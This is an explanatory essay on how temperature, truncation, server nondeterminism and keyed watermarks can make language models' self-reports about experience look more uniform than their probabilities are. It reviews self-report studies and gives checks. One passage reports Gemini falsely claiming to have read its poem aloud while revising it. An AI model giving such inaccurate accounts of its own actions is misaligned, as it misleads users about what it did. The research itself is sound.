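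Some applications store replies and return the stored text when they receive an identical request, so the sampler doesn't draw a new reply. Prompt caching doesn't cause this problem, because it stores the network's intermediate calculations for the prompt and the sampler still draws a new reply each time.

Asking the question fifty times in one chat also makes the answers dependent, because earlier answers become part of the prompt for later ones. A model that has just denied having experiences three times will probably deny it again. Memory features that carry information between chats could have a similar effect, so repeats should be separate requests with no shared history.

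### Why a temperature of 0 still varies

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, yet commercial services can return different replies to the same prompt at T = 0. The variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change the last digit. In common software, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A network adds up a great many numbers to compute each score. If two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny change can reverse their ranking, and everything after that token may then differ.

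In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published a study of why the order of the additions changes. In the passages that Willison (2025) quotes, the study attributes this to changes in server load. It rejects as the main cause the common explanation that processors work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and batch size affects how the software divides up its sums. A user's reply can therefore depend on how busy the service is. According to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs.

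The laboratory also released routines that do the arithmetic in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding these routines to SGLang, a program for serving models, and reports an average slowdown of about 34%, compared with 61.5% in the original study. A 34% slowdown is still a good reason for a busy provider to leave the routines off. SGLang's version also accepts a seed for each request, so a reply can be repeatable even at a temperature above 0.

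When answers still vary at T = 0, how often each one appears has little to do with the model's probabilities, so the variation shouldn't be treated as a small sample of its other answers. Suppose rounding shifts the gap between two tokens' scores by at most 0.01. If the model's probabilities are 55% for "No" and 45% for "Yes", the gap is 0.20, so every run returns "No". If they are 50.1% and 49.9%, the gap is 0.004, so the answer can flip, but how often it flips depends on the server's traffic. Variation at T = 0 can therefore reveal a near tie between two tokens somewhere in the reply, but in a long reply the tie may only have been between two ways of phrasing the same denial.

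### How a keyed watermark chooses tokens

A keyed watermark is a detectable pattern that the sampler creates by drawing its random numbers from a secret key and the preceding tokens. It helps providers identify text that their models wrote. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe SynthID-Text, which Google had by then introduced in its Gemini chatbots. In their experiments it chose each token as follows:

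1. Combine the key with the last four tokens to compute a seed.
2. Use the seed to give every token in the vocabulary a mark of 0 or 1 for each round of a tournament.
3. Draw candidates from the model's probabilities, after any temperature and truncation, and pair them up. The same token can appear more than once.
4. In each pair, keep the token with the higher mark for that round, or pick at random if the marks are equal.
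5. Pair up the winners and repeat with the next round's marks until one token is left.

Three rounds need eight candidates. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, which would need over a billion, but software can calculate each token's chance of winning without drawing all the candidates. Someone with the key can later recompute the marks and check whether a text contains more high-scoring tokens than chance would produce.

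Suppose "No" has a probability of 55%, "Yes" has 45%, and there is only one round. Both candidates are "No" with a probability of 0.55², or 30.25%, and both are "Yes" with a probability of 0.45², or 20.25%. The pair is mixed the rest of the time. If "No" has the higher mark, it wins every mixed pair and loses only when both candidates are "Yes", so its probability rises to 79.75%. If "Yes" has the higher mark, "No" wins only when both candidates are "No", and its probability falls to 30.25%. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks*, give the general formula for one round:

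qᵢ = pᵢ × (1 + gᵢ − ḡ)

Here pᵢ is the token's original probability, gᵢ is its mark, and ḡ is the average mark of all tokens, weighted by probability. For a favored "No" this gives 0.55 × (1 + 1 − 0.55), which is again 79.75%.

The two marks are equal for half of all keys, which leaves "No" at 55%. When they differ, each option is equally likely to have the higher mark, so the probability of "No" is equally likely to be 79.75% or 30.25%, which averages to 55%. The watermark therefore leaves the model's probabilities unchanged when averaged over keys, so Dathathri and colleagues call it "non-distortionary".

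But a provider that keeps one key doesn't average over keys, and further rounds push the probability towards the extremes. After two rounds in which the marks differ, "No" has a probability of 95.9%, 63.6%, 51.3% or 9.2%, depending on which option each round favored. Their average is still 55%. In a 30-round tournament, the marks differ in about 15 rounds, and for most keys the probability ends up close to 0 or 100%. Two replies that reach this choice with the same key and the same four preceding tokens would agree about 97% of the time, compared with 50.5% for independent draws.

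Unlike a low temperature, which favors the most probable token, a watermark can favor a less probable one. At a given point in a reply, roughly 45% of keys would make "Yes" the near-certain answer in this example, so a researcher could collect fifty "Yes" answers from a model that leans towards denial. An experience claim with a probability of 2% would almost never appear under most keys, but would appear almost every time under about one in fifty.

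### When repeats share their preceding tokens

The seed for each token depends only on the four tokens before it. At the start of a reply, those tokens come from the prompt, so they are the same each time someone repeats a question. Later on, every reply that contains "As for experience, I" uses the same seed for the next token, even if the replies began differently (assuming "for", "experience", the comma and "I" are one token each).

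If the same four tokens come up again within a reply, SynthID-Text samples the next token without the watermark. In its standard configuration, this safeguard doesn't work across replies, because the software clears its list of used contexts before each new one. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that this configuration causes "some reduction to inter-response diversity". Keeping the list for longer would preserve more diversity, but would make the watermark harder to detect and require more computation.

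Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SOLO*, measured how much the replies agree. They asked five open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, trivia and mathematics questions ten times each at T = 1 without truncation. Besides SynthID-Text, they tested the vLLM watermark, which a server's operator has to turn on. The vLLM watermark uses the key and the preceding tokens to compute a number uᵢ between 0 and 1 for each possible next token, then picks the token with the largest uᵢ^(1/pᵢ), where pᵢ is the model's probability for that token. Averaged over keys, this also reproduces the model's probabilities, but the key, the preceding tokens and the probabilities together determine the choice completely.

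The table shows how often all ten replies from the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were identical.

| Task | No watermark | vLLM's watermark | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia with reasoning | 2% | 88% | 45% |
| Trivia in a fixed template | 0% | 99% | 33% |
| School mathematics | 0% | 8% | 1% |
| School mathematics in a fixed template | 0% | 23% | 0.3% |

When the model gave only a short answer to each trivia question, vLLM's watermark made all ten replies identical for 99.9% of questions, compared with 36% without it. The watermark also reduced how well the size of the majority predicted whether the majority answer was correct, from 83% to 50% on a scale where 50% is chance.

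Identical wording is a strict test, so Guo and colleagues also compared the final answers. Their measure, agreement inflation, is the share of the ordinary disagreement between pairs of replies that the watermark removes:

inflation = (A − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

A is the probability that two watermarked replies give the same answer, and A₀ is the same probability without a watermark. On trivia, inflation with SynthID-Text averaged 44% and ranged from 27% to 61% across models and formats. On mathematics, it ranged from −14% to 40%, so the watermark sometimes slightly increased disagreement. Long calculations give replies many chances to diverge, and by the end their earlier steps may already have led to different answers.

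Guo and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the inflation equals the correlation between answers, so the design-effect formula can be reused for repeated answers at T = 0. At a correlation of 0.44, fifty replies are equivalent to 50 / (1 + 0.44 × 49), or about 2.2 independent ones. The margin of error around 70% would then be so wide that it would be hard to tell from the fifty replies whether the model usually denies or usually affirms having experiences.

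Replies that diverge early can also become linked again. Guo and colleagues use the term "template funnel" for a run of tokens, such as "The answer is", that many replies share just before the answer. Those replies then have the same preceding tokens when the model generates the answer. Adding a random string to each prompt therefore helped only partly with vLLM's watermark, and 81% of the short trivia questions still got ten identical answers. Stock phrases such as "As an AI language model, I" could act as funnels in self-reports, although the study didn't include any.

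One-word surveys have a further problem with vLLM's default watermark, which chooses each token using numbers that depend only on the key and earlier tokens in the reply. The first token has no earlier tokens, so its numbers are the same in every reply to every prompt. If "Yes" and "No" are the only options, the answer is "Yes" whenever its probability is above a cutoff. The cutoff depends on the key and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Greedy decoding does the same with a fixed cutoff of 0.5. If a key sets the cutoff at 0.2, every question where "Yes" has a probability of 0.23 gets "Yes" every time, and asking many different questions doesn't average the error away.

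### Why quality tests can miss this

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would watermark text from future Claude models, partly to comply with the EU's AI Act. *How Claude’s text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the method as a version of SynthID-Text in which a key and "a few words that come before" determine the choice of the next word. It states that the method has no practical impact on the quality or content of Claude's outputs, and that internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability.

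The published evidence on quality is strong. Dathathri and colleagues compared user feedback on about 20 million Gemini responses, some watermarked and some not. Thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller experiment, people compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side and showed no significant preference.

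However, these tests rate each reply separately, so they can't detect links between replies. Suppose 1,000 people each ask a different question, and each question has a 55/45 split between two equally good answers. If the preceding tokens differ from question to question, about 550 people will get the first answer with or without a watermark, and their ratings should be the same. If all 1,000 people ask the same question, about 550 will still get the first answer without a watermark, but with a watermark the number could be close to 0 or 1,000. Each person still gets a good answer, so only someone who collected the replies would notice the difference.

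Gloaguen and colleagues measured how varied a model's replies were separately from their quality. They gave the model 100 prompts 100 times each and checked how much the wording of the replies overlapped. Among watermarks that were equally easy to detect, those that preserved quality best tended to produce the least varied replies. They conclude that an evaluation has to repeat the same prompt, even for a watermark that leaves the probabilities unchanged on average.

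Anthropic compares its watermark to a board game in which the players replace the dice with the digits of pi, starting from a randomly chosen digit. The moves in any one game are as unpredictable as before. This comparison fits a single reply, but asking the same question again is more like playing a second game from the same starting digit, because the seed comes from the same key and the same preceding words. The players would then get the same numbers in both games.

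Anthropic also describes the word choices that carry the watermark as low-stakes, such as "overcast" or "grey" in a sentence about the weather. The tournament in the published version of SynthID-Text uses only probabilities and marks, so it treats a choice between "don't" and "may" in a self-report like a choice between two adjectives.

### What the providers have not disclosed

How much this affects commercial chatbots depends on details that are not public. Dathathri and colleagues published the settings for their experiments and state that the Gemini chatbots used the non-distortionary version, but Google may have changed the configuration since 2024. Anthropic hasn't said how many preceding tokens its version uses, how many rounds the tournament has, or whether the software stores used contexts between replies. Raschka's explanation of Claude's watermark, which draws on Anthropic's published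 materials, also describes the context only as one or more previous tokens.

It is also unclear how often the keys change. If a provider used a new key every day, fifty replies collected in one afternoon would share a key, but fifty replies collected one per day would be close to independent. Anthropic states that its key reveals nothing about users or their chats, which suggests that different people's replies share keys. If so, opening a new account would not make the replies more independent.

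Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the watermark for every current Claude model, in its apps, its API and its cloud partners' services. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several other older models, the exception for changed sampling settings could distort a comparison between temperatures. Replies at the default temperature would carry the watermark, but replies at a lower one might not, so answers could vary more at the lower temperature.

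No published study appears to measure how watermarks affect self-reports. The trivia results suggest that watermarks affect short answers most, and many studies of self-reports ask for short answers. The size of the effect on a question about experience is unknown, even for the open models that Guo and colleagues tested.

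## What have experiments on model self-reports found?

An experiment at one sampling setting shows how often a model makes a claim at that setting, but not how much the setting affected that frequency. Measuring the effect requires asking the same questions at several settings. Prestes (2026), in *Simulated Selfhood in LLMs*, did this with five small open-weight models of up to 7 billion parameters: TinyLlama, Hermes 3, StableLM Zephyr, Mistral 7B Instruct and OpenChat 3.5.

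The 21 prompts covered identity, consciousness, memory, agency, embodiment, morality and introspection. Each model answered each prompt ten times in separate chats, with no system prompt, which gave 1,050 replies at a temperature of 0.7. Repeating this at temperatures of 0.2 and 1 gave another 2,100. Top-p stayed at 0.95, and replies had a 100-token limit. Prestes doesn't report top-k or min-p, but both may have been active, because the models ran on a Python version of llama.cpp, whose server turns them on by default.

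Software then compared every pair of the ten replies to each prompt. It scored how similar the two replies were in meaning, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, and a separate classifier labeled whether they contradicted each other. The table gives the average similarity and the share of contradictory pairs.

| Model | Similarity at T = 0.2 | At 0.7 | At 1 | Contradictions at T = 0.2 | At 0.7 | At 1 |
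|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 15.3% | 19.2% | 20.1% |
| Mistral | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 13.2% | 21.4% | 22.7% |
| OpenChat | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 29.3% | 31.4% | 28.5% |
| StableLM | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 16.2% | 9.1% | 8.0% |
| TinyLlama | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 19.2% | 31.9% | 34.3% |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 18.6% | 22.6% | 22.7% |

All five models described themselves more uniformly at T = 0.2 than at higher temperatures, and most of the change came between 0.2 and 0.7. This fits the temperature formula, which changes a 70/30 split far more between those two settings than between 0.7 and 1. Prestes concludes that a stable self-description comes partly from the generation settings.

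However, the similarity score, which changed most, is a poor measure of consistency. Ten people rated how consistent the self-descriptions in 80 pairs of replies were, and their ratings had almost no correlation with similarity (0.08) but correlated much more strongly with the contradiction score (−0.71). Contradictions fell only from about 23% to 19% on average when the temperature dropped from 1 to 0.2. If every prompt had a single fork with an 87/13 split, the contradiction rate would be about 23% at T = 1 and almost zero at T = 0.2. Contradictions may have persisted because some splits were close to even, because the replies contained several forks, or because the classifier made mistakes.

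In StableLM, contradictions became rarer as the temperature rose, although the replies became less alike. Prestes noticed that this model often drifted between personas. This might explain the result, because two replies in unrelated personas can differ completely without contradicting each other.

Contradiction rates on consciousness also varied widely between models. At T = 0.7, 44% of Mistral's pairs on that theme were contradictory, compared with 4% of StableLM's. An even split between two opposite stances would give 50%. Prestes gives this breakdown only for T = 0.7 and doesn't count how many replies affirm or deny experience, so it's impossible to tell from the data whether the lowest temperature made a majority stance look unanimous.

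### Near-unanimous claims of experience

Cameron Berg, Diogo de Lucena and Judd Rosenblatt got much more uniform answers in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*. They tested seven commercial models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the experimental condition, they told the model to focus on its own focus and continuously feed its output back into its input. After it wrote a continuation, they asked what, if anything, the direct subjective experience was. In the three control conditions, the model wrote about the Roman Empire before the question, wrote about consciousness as a concept before the question, or received the question with no introduction.

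Each condition had 50 trials at a temperature of 0.5. The methods section gives no truncation setting. Another language model scored each answer as 1 if it reported an experience and 0 if it did not.

After the self-referential prompt, five of the seven models reported an experience in all 50 trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash reported one in 96% of trials and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 66%. In the control conditions, six of the models reported one in 0% to 2% of trials. But Claude 4 Opus reported one in 100% of trials with no introduction, 82% after writing about the Roman Empire and 22% after writing about consciousness.

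Compared with T = 1, a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds between two candidate tokens, which lets us estimate how much it could have exaggerated these rates. If one token determined the stance, 66% at T = 0.5 would correspond to 58% at T = 1, and 96% would correspond to 83%. Fifty claims in fifty trials are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate as low as 94% at T = 0.5, which would correspond to 80% at T = 1. Likewise, zero claims in fifty trials are compatible with a rate as high as 20% at T = 1.

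At worst, the temperature could have turned a contrast of 80% versus 20% into 100% versus 0%. This is only a rough guide, because free-form answers can branch at several points and a low temperature favors stock phrases. But if the two prompts had produced identical answer distributions, the same sampler would have kept them identical, so the self-referential prompt did affect the models' answers. The size of that effect at T = 1 is unknown.

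The scoring could also have produced unanimity. The judge had only two options, so it had to score answers that left the question open as either claims or denials of experience. One of the paper's sample answers from Claude 4 Opus, given with no introduction, includes the words "I cannot identify a clear subjective experience". In the paper's results, all 50 answers in that condition nevertheless count as reports of experience. Either the samples are not typical, or the judge counted some expressions of uncertainty as experience claims.

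Berg and colleagues also had each model describe its current state in five adjectives, 20 times per condition. The average similarity between sets of adjectives was 0.657 after the self-referential prompt and 0.628 after a prompt about the Roman Empire. They take this as a sign that different models converge on a shared state. The difference is small, and the significance test treats 9,591 pairs as independent even though they come from only 139 replies. Some pairs come from the same model, and a low temperature would make those more alike.

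The results of their experiment on Llama 3.3 70B are harder to attribute to sampling. They altered features of the model's internal activity associated with deception and role-play, then asked the model whether it was subjectively conscious. It said yes in 96% of 50 trials when they weakened the features and in 16% when they strengthened them. The description of this experiment doesn't give the temperature. If the temperature was the same in both cases, it could have widened the gap but not created it.

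### Denials measured without a sampler

Kaiser and Enderby avoided much of this problem by reading the probability of "Yes" directly. They tested eight open-weight models with 0.6 to 120 billion parameters. When a model answered without reasoning first, nothing was sampled, so neither temperature nor truncation could have affected the result.

Llama 3.1 70B gave "Yes" an average probability of 0.03 on 82 questions about whether it can feel particular emotions, such as enjoyment. Sampling at T = 1 with no truncation would therefore produce "No" about 97% of the time. A low temperature could exaggerate the model's denial more on the more general questions about consciousness, where the average probability of "Yes" was 0.22.

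They also tried one of Berg and colleagues' self-referential prompts. The average probability of "Yes" rose from 0.22 to 0.45 in Llama and from 0.09 to 0.16 in GPT-OSS-20b, in addition to the rise in Qwen3-32b described earlier. These shifts are in the same direction as those in the commercial models but much smaller. The models, questions and answer formats also differed, so we can't attribute the gap to temperature.

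The prompt also changed other answers. Llama's average probability of answering "Yes" fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when the questions asked whether humans are conscious, and from 0.82 to 0.47 when they asked whether the model is *not* conscious. After the prompt, Llama was about as likely to say "Yes" when asked whether it is conscious as when asked whether it isn't. This looks more like confusion than a new belief that it is conscious. Greedy decoding would have hidden the confusion, because Llama would have answered "No" every time to a question with a "Yes" probability of 0.45.

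When the models reasoned before answering, sampling could have affected the reasoning, but Kaiser and Enderby don't report the sampler's settings. On 14 questions about vision, GPT-OSS-20b's average probability of "Yes" was 0.49, with a standard deviation of 0.51. Probabilities can only vary that much if about half are close to 0 and half close to 1. Once the reasoning had ended, the final answer was therefore almost certain on nearly every question. The figures appear to use one chain of reasoning per question, so they don't show how often a second chain would have reached the opposite answer.

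Some of the firm answers weren't about the model. When Qwen3-32b was asked whether "you" can hear rhythm in music or speech, its reasoning treated the question as one about the user and discussed human hearing. It then gave "Yes" a probability of 1.00. Anyone who saw only the "Yes" would have recorded it as a claim that the model has experiences.

### When temperature changes little

If a model's answers are already nearly unanimous at T = 1, a lower temperature can't make them much more uniform. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) found good evidence that this happens with ratings of emotion. Six models rated how strongly they would express feelings such as pride, guilt or anger in everyday situations, on a scale from 1 to 6. The models had to answer as a white American, a Mexican or a Chilean, so the ratings are role-play and not self-reports. They are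 still relevant because surveys of model feelings often use the same kind of scale.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues had each model rate each of 48 combinations of situation and emotion 190 times per persona. They used default temperatures in the main experiment and don't mention truncation in their description of the settings. They then tested Mistral 7B at temperatures of 0.2, 0.7, 1.0, 1.3 and 2.0. Most comparisons between temperatures showed no statistically significant difference, and most of the significant differences were negligible in size. On many prompts, nearly all the ratings were the same at every temperature. Higher temperatures mainly affected the surrounding text, which became wordier and less often followed the required format.

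The temperature formula predicts this for a very lopsided distribution. If a model gives one rating a probability of 99.9% at T = 1, that rating still has 97% at T = 2 and practically 100% at T = 0.2. Training would already have concentrated this model's probabilities, so a researcher might wrongly attribute unanimous ratings at T = 0.2 to the sampler.

Temperature had a large effect in at least one model, though. Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured variety by the effective number of ratings in use, which is 1 if every answer is the same and 6 if all six ratings are equally common. Across the six models, the average for the American persona was 2.8, compared with 4.9 for the human participants. Qwen 3 32B gave the least varied ratings for that persona at its default temperature, but raising the temperature to 1 increased its effective number by 3.4. Its uniform ratings had therefore depended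 heavily on the settings. The paper doesn't give the default temperature, so it is unclear how much the temperature was raised.

Phi 4 couldn't complete the test because it rambled and stopped giving ratings at high temperatures. The paper also states that the OpenAI model accepted only its default temperature, yet its temperature comparison reports a small, statistically significant increase in variety for this model's Chilean persona. If the temperature never changed, that increase is the difference between two runs at the same setting. Small differences in the other models could also be due to chance.

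The format of the answers could explain why Bhattacharyya and colleagues' results may seem to conflict with Prestes's, even though both tested versions of Mistral 7B Instruct. A rating is usually a single token, while a 100-token self-description can contain several points where choosing a different token changes what follows. Temperature could therefore affect conversations even if it hardly affects ratings.

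Answers about experience may also vary more than answers on other subjects. In an informal experiment described in two online posts, a Gemini model answered twelve questions 30 times each at T = 0.7. On a scale where 0 means identical, the average difference in meaning between replies was 0.34 for the four questions about its own experience, 0.19 for the four philosophical questions on subjects such as free will, and 0.11 for the four questions with checkable answers.

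This is weak evidence. Only the questions about experience followed a self-referential prompt, which may have made the answers more varied. The experiment also relied on the same kind of similarity score that barely matched human judgments in Prestes's study. And because the experiment used only one temperature, it can't show how much of the variety depended on the sampler.

### Can a model tell how it is being sampled?

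A model's network does not receive the temperature setting as an input, because the sampler applies it after the network has computed its scores. Unless the prompt mentions the temperature, the model's only clue to it is the text already sampled. A model that could detect its temperature might be able to warn readers that its answers look too uniform.

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) tested whether this clue is enough. They first asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its sampling temperature. It usually denied having one, and sometimes confused the term with body temperature. They got better results when they asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low.

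In one of Comșa and Shanahan's examples, a model sampled at a temperature of 0.5 wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and concluded that its temperature was low because the sentence was simple and factual. In another, at a temperature of 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" and "quivering scents" and concluded that its temperature was high. Both answers were correct, but Comșa and Shanahan don't report how often the model was right, and they acknowledge that it was sometimes wrong.

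They argue that the correct answers count as a minimal form of introspection. On their definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. Here the temperature affected the style of the sentence, and the model reasoned from that style to its report. They contrast this with a case where Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and then claimed to have read it aloud several times while revising it. It had not done so, and its description most likely imitated what human writers say about their work.

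*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues that this definition is too broad. Suppose someone takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can now correctly report a fever, but only by reading a thermometer that anyone else could read. Song and colleagues reserve the word "introspection" for a process that is more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same amount of computation or less.

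They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2, running each prompt three times at each temperature. They report no truncation settings. The prompts asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft). They then asked the model to judge its own temperature, as in Comșa and Shanahan's experiment.

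All four models nearly always answered "HIGH" after being asked to write a crazy sentence and "LOW" after being asked to write a factual one, whatever the real temperature was. The subject of the sentence mattered less, but three of the models answered "HIGH" more often after writing about a fictional creature than after writing about an elephant.

In a second experiment, Song and colleagues compared each model's judgment of its own temperature with judgments by other models that saw only the prompt and the sentence. They used sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above. The models did no better than chance, and they judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models did.

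The design partly explains the chance-level accuracy. There were as many low temperatures as high ones, so a model that always answers "HIGH" after a crazy sentence is right exactly half the time. Two-thirds of the prompts specified a style, so models had little chance to do well by inferring the temperature from the style of their sentence. The overall result therefore doesn't show that Comșa and Shanahan's method fails when the prompt doesn't specify a style. It is evidence against models having direct access to the temperature, since a model with such access could have ignored the style and answered correctly.

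In principle, a model could do better than an outsider even without direct access to its temperature. A high temperature makes the sampler choose more tokens to which the model assigned low probability, and a different model would assign different probabilities to the same sentence. A model that could compare the chosen tokens with its own probabilities would have evidence that other models lack. One short sentence may contain too few tokens for this comparison to help. Song and colleagues also note that earlier work found some privileged access in larger models after special training, so their own results may not hold for newer systems.

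### Asking a model how sure it is

Suppose two users give the same model the same prompt, a question about experience, and both get a flat "No", one at T = 1 and the other at T = 0.1. Both then ask "How sure are you?" The two conversations contain exactly the same text, so the network computes the same probabilities for the next reply, and the model's answer cannot depend on which temperature produced the first "No".

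Zhang and colleagues found only a weak correlation between stated confidence and probability, as described earlier. Stated confidence might still carry some information about how the model's probabilities were divided, because the original question is still in the network's input. But the sampler also affects the confidence statement itself. If the model would answer "very sure" 60% of the time and "not sure" 40% of the time at T = 1, a temperature of 0.2 changes this to 88% and 12%, assuming that one token decides between them. The user would then see a firm answer followed by firm confidence in it, both exaggerated by the sampler.

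Longer answers contain more clues, but those clues can mislead. In Song and colleagues' experiment, the models judged their temperature from their writing style, which the prompt had dictated. A model that has just written three confident paragraphs denying experience might take their tone as evidence that it is certain. Neither temperature study tested this, but the possibility is a good reason not to treat the second answer as independent confirmation of the first.

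Comșa and Shanahan mention a more promising approach, in which a model generates several hidden answers to the same question and reports how well they agree. This would link the report to the model's actual tendencies, but only if the hidden answers came from a suitable sampler. At a temperature of 0.2, a 70/30 split would look almost unanimous, so the model would report near-certainty. At a temperature of 1 without truncation, the answers would split about 70/30. A user with access to the same settings could run the same test and count the answers instead of relying on the model's report.

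## How can a reader tell whether the sampler produced the conviction?

The source of the conviction is easiest to check with an open-weight model, because whoever runs it controls the sampler and can read the network's probabilities. If those probabilities already heavily favor denial, the conviction comes from the model. The sampler produced it if the probabilities are divided but the sampled replies are uniform.

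### Reading the probabilities at a fork

The most direct check reads the probabilities at the point where the stance is still open:

1. Draw a few dozen replies at T = 1 without truncation and find a place where denials and other answers diverge.
2. Cut a reply just before that place, so that it ends with, for example, "As for experience, I".
3. Request the log-probabilities of the possible next tokens and convert each one with p = exp(log-probability). A log-probability of −0.48 means 62%, and −3.91 means 2%.
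4. Let the model finish the reply many times after each leading token, and count the stances.

Step 4 matters because different tokens can lead to the same stance, as "do" and "am" did in the earlier example. The result covers only replies that reach this fork, so if many replies take another route, the researcher has to repeat the steps there.

With vLLM, a researcher can specify up to 128 tokens and get their log-probabilities, even if they rank too low for the usual list of top tokens. By default, vLLM returns the values from before temperature and truncation, but its "processed" mode returns the values from after both. Comparing the two shows how the sampler changed these tokens' probabilities at the point where the answer could have gone another way.

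One answer can correspond to several tokens, such as "Yes", "yes" and either of them after a space, so their probabilities need to be added together. Martorell and Bianchi did this for their 0-to-9 ratings. The ten digits together accounted for 99.9% of the probability on average, but the share could fall as low as 72%. A researcher who rescales "Yes" and "No" to sum to 100% should report how much probability lay outside them, because some of it might belong to tokens that begin a hedge or refusal.

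Martorell and Bianchi also compared three ways of reading the same 32,000 answers. They measured the spread of each in bits of entropy, where 3.32 would mean that all ten digits were equally common. Depending on the feeling, the spread was 0.53 to 1.06 for greedy answers, 0.87 to 1.69 for answers sampled at T = 0.8, and 0.85 to 1.54 for averages weighted by probability. For happiness, the weighted averages correlated best with the measurement taken inside the network after the question, at 0.44, compared with 0.35 for greedy answers and 0.31 for sampled ones.

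The first token of a reply is often a poor place to check for the sampler's effect, because a near-certain opening can come before the choice that matters. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that Google's instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B-it gave its most likely first token a mean probability of 0.995 on school mathematics. Yet forcing the model to start with a less likely token hardly changed how often it reached the right answer.

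First-token probabilities can mislead even on multiple-choice questions. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared them with the answers instruction-tuned models then wrote, and found that they were a very poor guide to those answers. It describes them as especially unreliable on sensitive topics, where models often refuse to answer. Questions about experience may well be among those topics, so probabilities measured at a token where possible answers diverge need to be checked against complete replies.

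### Comparing complete replies

For the second check, the reader asks the same question many times at T = 1 with truncation off, then again under the usual defaults. In vLLM, the first batch needs a temperature of 1, a top-p of 1, a top-k of 0 and a min-p of 0, with the penalties for repetition off. If the operator has configured a watermark, vLLM applies it unless the request turns it off. The length limit also needs to be raised, because vLLM's Python interface stops after 16 tokens by default, which would cut off most caveats at the end of a denial.

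Writing out every setting is safest with vLLM, as it is with llama.cpp, because a vLLM server can fill in missing settings from the model's configuration file. For one Qwen model, that file set top-k to 1, which amounts to greedy decoding, so raising the temperature had no effect.

The same file is a good source of settings for the second batch. According to Together AI's *Where can I locate the default parameter values for a specific model?*, the file for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct gives a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9. Suppose a researcher draws 200 replies under each set of settings and counts 140 denials (70%) in the reference batch and 161 (80.5%) under the defaults. The difference is 10.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8, so the defaults have probably made the model look firmer. With 50 replies per batch, the margin would be about 17 points, and the same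 difference could easily be due to chance.

The person who sorts the replies into stances shouldn't know which batch each reply came from. Otherwise, if they expect firmer answers under the default sampler settings, they may count borderline replies as denials in that batch and as open in the other.

### What a temperature sweep reveals

A temperature sweep repeats the question at several temperatures and keeps everything else fixed. If a single choice between two tokens decides the stance, the log-odds rule from earlier gives

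ln[s(T) / (1 − s(T))] = L × (1/T)

Here s(T) is the share of denials at temperature T, and L is the log-odds of denial at T = 1. A graph of the log-odds of denial at temperature T against 1/T is a straight line through the origin with slope L.

The table compares this case with three others. The first is the earlier example of a 40% denial against three 20% affirmations. The second is the earlier denial with three possible reservations, each 30% likely, and for this case the table counts only denials with no reservations. The third is the 70/30 split again, with a top-p of 0.9 applied after temperature.

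| Temperature | 1/T | One 70/30 fork | One denial, three affirmations | Three possible reservations | 70/30 fork with top-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 60% | 32% | 22% | 60% |
| 1 | 1 | 70% | 40% | 34% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 84% | 57% | 60% | 84% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 97% | 84% | 91% | 100% |

For the single fork, the log-odds are 0.42, 0.85, 1.69 and 3.39, so they double whenever 1/T doubles. With three affirmative wordings, the points still lie on a straight line, but it meets the vertical axis at −1.10 instead of zero. That number is −ln 3, and the 3 is the number of competing wordings. (Real wordings are rarely equally likely, so the line would bend somewhat.)

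With three possible reservations, the log-odds rise from −1.26 to 2.26 in a slight curve. At 200 replies per temperature, random error would hide the curve, so a researcher couldn't tell this case from one with several wordings. But the majority changes as the temperature falls, which can't happen with a single two-way fork, and that change is reason enough to doubt that the low-temperature majority is the model's own.

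Truncation produces a sudden jump when it is applied after temperature. With top-p, the 70/30 fork follows the straight line until the temperature drops below about 0.39, where the majority passes 90% and top-p removes the minority. If the software truncates before applying temperature, there is no jump, because the same tokens are missing at every temperature.

A share that stays at 70% throughout the sweep suggests that the temperature setting has no effect, since only an even split should stay the same when temperature works. The service may be ignoring the setting. Shares of exactly 0% or 100% can't be used to fit a line because their log-odds are infinite. At temperatures well above 1, text sampled without truncation may turn into nonsense, so temperatures between 0.5 and 1 are usually the most useful.

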